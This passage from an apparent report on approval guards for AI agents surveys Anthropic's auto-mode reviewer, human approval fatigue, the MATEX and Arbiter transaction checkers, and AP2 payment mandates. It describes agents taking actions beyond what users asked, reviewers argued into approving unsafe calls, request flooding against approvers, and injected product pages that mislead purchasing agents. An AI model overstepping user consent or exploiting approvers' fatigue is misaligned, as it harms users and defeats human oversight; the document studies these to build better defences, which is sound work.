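Removing the agent's explanation from the card changed at most two of 34 decisions for any model, although a few models then refused somewhat more harmless requests. Anthropic found a larger effect in auto mode, where the reviewing model did worse when it was given the agent's messages and tool outputs. This may be because the models in the ASU test were given one short explanation beside one call, while an agent in a long coding session has many chances to argue that an action is safe. Anthropic removes the agent's messages and tool outputs but keeps the user's messages, because when the reviewing model was given only the calls, it blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

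When auto mode's reviewer ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, it blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary calls by Anthropic's staff and missed 17 percent of 52 real actions that exceeded what the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change doesn't authorise overwriting the project's history. Better decoding wouldn't have prevented these mistakes, because the model had already interpreted the command correctly.

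### Approval fatigue

Users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most prompts concern routine commands, so that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. Users reject 39 percent of the plans the agent proposes, so they do object when they read closely.

Anthropic tested this more directly through a research vendor, which hired 1,053 people for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 13.6 percent refused it, while auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

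These prompts showed the dangerous command accurately, so a false description did not cause the testers' failure. Testers refused only six commands that auto mode would have allowed. Requiring both checks would therefore have raised the catch rate only from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

Anthropic sells the product that did better, which is a reason for caution. The testers also worked in a test environment with none of their own data at risk, and developers may be more careful with their own projects. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, which could have made them more attentive than usual.

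Frequent prompts also lead people to weaken the rules. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written their own rule allowing some shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off.

An agent under hostile influence can exploit an approver's fatigue by repeatedly asking for approval. Kodathala and colleagues could check seven agent runtimes for a limit on requests, and none had one. ASU allows one open request per session and six calls per minute, and it locks the agent out after three refusals. These limits reduced the success rate of flooding a simulated approver with requests from 100 percent to between 45 and 60 percent. The rate is still high because each remaining request is another chance for the approver to make a mistake.

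Asking for approval less often helps only if the rules can block harmful actions that no longer trigger a prompt. In a simulation with an approver who tired over ten tasks, attacks succeeded in 35 percent of sessions when the guard asked about everything and in 62 percent when it never asked. Asking only about amounts and new payees lowered the rate to 31 percent, but 25 of those percentage points came from actions that the rules allowed without a prompt. The ranking of these policies also depended on how quickly the approver was assumed to tire. Making the rules more precise is a safer way to reduce prompts than asking less often about the same actions. For example, a rule that allows payments of up to 200 euros to the landlord removes a monthly prompt without allowing payments to anyone else.

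### Explaining a transaction in words

An approver who reads every field may still not understand a complicated blockchain transaction. For *MATEX*, Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 cryptocurrency users and found that even experienced ones approved transactions they couldn't interpret. Many relied on rules of thumb, such as rejecting any unlimited approval, but these often fail when a transaction involves several contracts.

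MATEX uses several language-model agents to explain a transaction. One labels familiar token movements and marks the unclear ones, and another looks up contract interfaces and documentation. A "Synthesizer" combines the evidence into a three- or four-sentence explanation, and a "Safety Auditor" checks it for missing risks. MATEX needs a list of all the calls and token movements in the transaction, so a wallet would have to simulate the transaction before MATEX could explain it.

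To evaluate such explanations, Peng and colleagues created TxSum, a dataset of 100 Ethereum transactions from October 2025. Graduate researchers wrote a summary of each transaction and labelled the purpose, mechanism and result of every token movement. The researchers then tested MATEX on 20 active users. On complex transactions, the users answered 35.3 percent of questions correctly with an ordinary transaction viewer, 52.9 percent with explanations from a single agent, and 76.5 percent with MATEX. (Twenty people answering three questions each would give 60 answers, but the percentages fit 51, so some answers may be missing.)

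In another test, users decided whether to sign five transactions from real attacks and five harmless ones. They rejected 36 percent of the malicious transactions with the viewer alone and 88 percent with MATEX. With MATEX, they also rejected slightly fewer harmless transactions, 8 percent instead of 12. The samples are small, but such a large increase in rejected malicious transactions probably reflects a real benefit.

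The explanations were less reliable. Experts judged that only 76 percent of MATEX's summaries described the outcome correctly, including fees and approvals. Some left out small fees or implicit approvals. Leaving out an approval can be serious, since an approval like the one in the earlier transaction lets a spender take all the USDC in an account. Users also trusted MATEX's explanations more than the raw view, so a clear summary that omits something could make them confident about a transaction they should reject.

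A summary from a separate model is more independent than the acting agent's own, but it is still unverified, and a malicious developer might influence it through the documentation the model looks up. The guard should therefore keep the decoded fields on the card and use fixed templates to write the lines about recipients, approvals and changes of ownership. The model can explain those lines, but its text shouldn't replace them or be used as input to the rules.

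### Comparing the transaction with the request

A model can also compare what the user requested with what the transaction does. *Auditable LLM Arbiter for DeFi Security*, a 2026 workshop paper by Yao, Jagannath and colleagues, gives the example of a user who wants to swap 1,500 USDC for at least 0.50 WETH. The software that builds the trade sets the minimum at 0.48 WETH instead. The blockchain will accept this transaction because it breaks none of the blockchain's rules.

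The Arbiter system extracts the tokens, amounts and deadlines from the request and the transaction. It uses fixed checks for facts such as token addresses and decimal places, and uses a language model to interpret the request and look for signs of manipulation. If a critical check fails, Arbiter rejects the transaction without running the remaining checks.

Yao and colleagues tested Arbiter on a dataset of 18,000 pairs of requests and transactions from three financial services on Ethereum:

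| Method | Uniswap | Compound | CoW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbiter | 99.9% | 97.4% | 96.2% |
| fixed rules only | 66.1% | 44.1% | 83.2% |
| best method using only a model | 72.5% | 69.7% | 61.7% |

The methods that used only a model did worse than they may appear to, because refusing everything would be correct for the three quarters of pairs in the dataset that contain a violation. The model was GPT-4o, and current models would probably do better. On two of the three services, GPT-4o was less accurate with the work divided into five steps than with a single prompt, because mistakes about decimals and addresses carried over from one step to the next.

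Arbiter accepted between 0.1 and 3.0 percent of the transactions it should have refused. On CoW, it also refused about 9 percent of correct transactions. It takes five to seven seconds per transaction, which is acceptable for an occasional trade but slow for an agent that makes hundreds of payments.

The test was easier than real use because a language model wrote the requests from the transactions and had to copy every number and token exactly. Real users often say something like "swap some dollars for ether", which gives the checks much less to compare. Experts also have to design a new set of checks for each service.

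Arbiter's input is a structured transaction with readable names and amounts, so its verdict is only as reliable as the source of that input. If the guard's decoder produces the input from the bytes, Arbiter compares the request with the real transaction. If the trading software writes it instead, the input is only that software's summary, and a false one could pass every check.

### Valid mandates for unwanted purchases

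Even when every field is correct and matches the request, the user may not want the action. This can happen with payment mandates, which are signed records used to prove what a user authorised an agent to buy. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which uses these mandates, in September 2025.

When the user is present, the merchant signs the final checkout, and the agent prepares one mandate for the purchase and another for the payment. Both contain a hash of that checkout, so nobody can use the payment mandate for a different checkout. A "Trusted Surface", a display that no language model controls, shows the mandates' contents to the user and obtains consent. When the user is absent, the agent signs the mandates itself, within limits that the user signed earlier, such as a budget or a list of merchants. The AP2 specification requires deterministic code to validate mandates,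 even if a language model acts as the merchant or another participant.

AP2's checks rejected every attempt by Kodathala and colleagues to alter an amount or redirect a payment, but the researchers found weaknesses outside the checks. The sample approval card displays a name that the merchant chooses, while the mandate is tied to the merchant's identifier, so two payees can look the same on the card. A budget for several purchases also works only if the developer's software stores and adds up the earlier payments.

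None of this protects the choices the agent makes before anyone signs. Suppose a user asks an agent to buy the cheapest valve that fits their boiler. A dishonest product page convinces the agent that only a 140-euro valve will fit, although a 60-euro one would work. The mandate correctly lists the valve, the merchant and the price. Every check passes after the user signs it, and they pay 80 euros too much.

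Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, examined this gap in the current version of AP2. They catalogued 48 threats, including ones in which product data, tool results or messages from other agents mislead the agent before it prepares a mandate. They rated eight as high risk and demonstrated all eight on a system they built, because no complete public deployment was available. The demonstrations show that these attacks are possible, but not how common they are.

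The danger is greater when the user is absent. A user who is present at least sees the 140-euro price and may question it. If the user has instead signed a 150-euro budget in advance, the agent can complete the purchase before the user learns which valve it chose.

To catch such a mistake, the approver needs evidence that didn't come through the agent, such as the boiler maker's parts list or other sellers' prices. The guard can supply some of this for routine purchases, for example by comparing the decoded price with what the user last paid. If the user has never bought the part before, someone may have to look at the alternatives as well as the part the agent selected.
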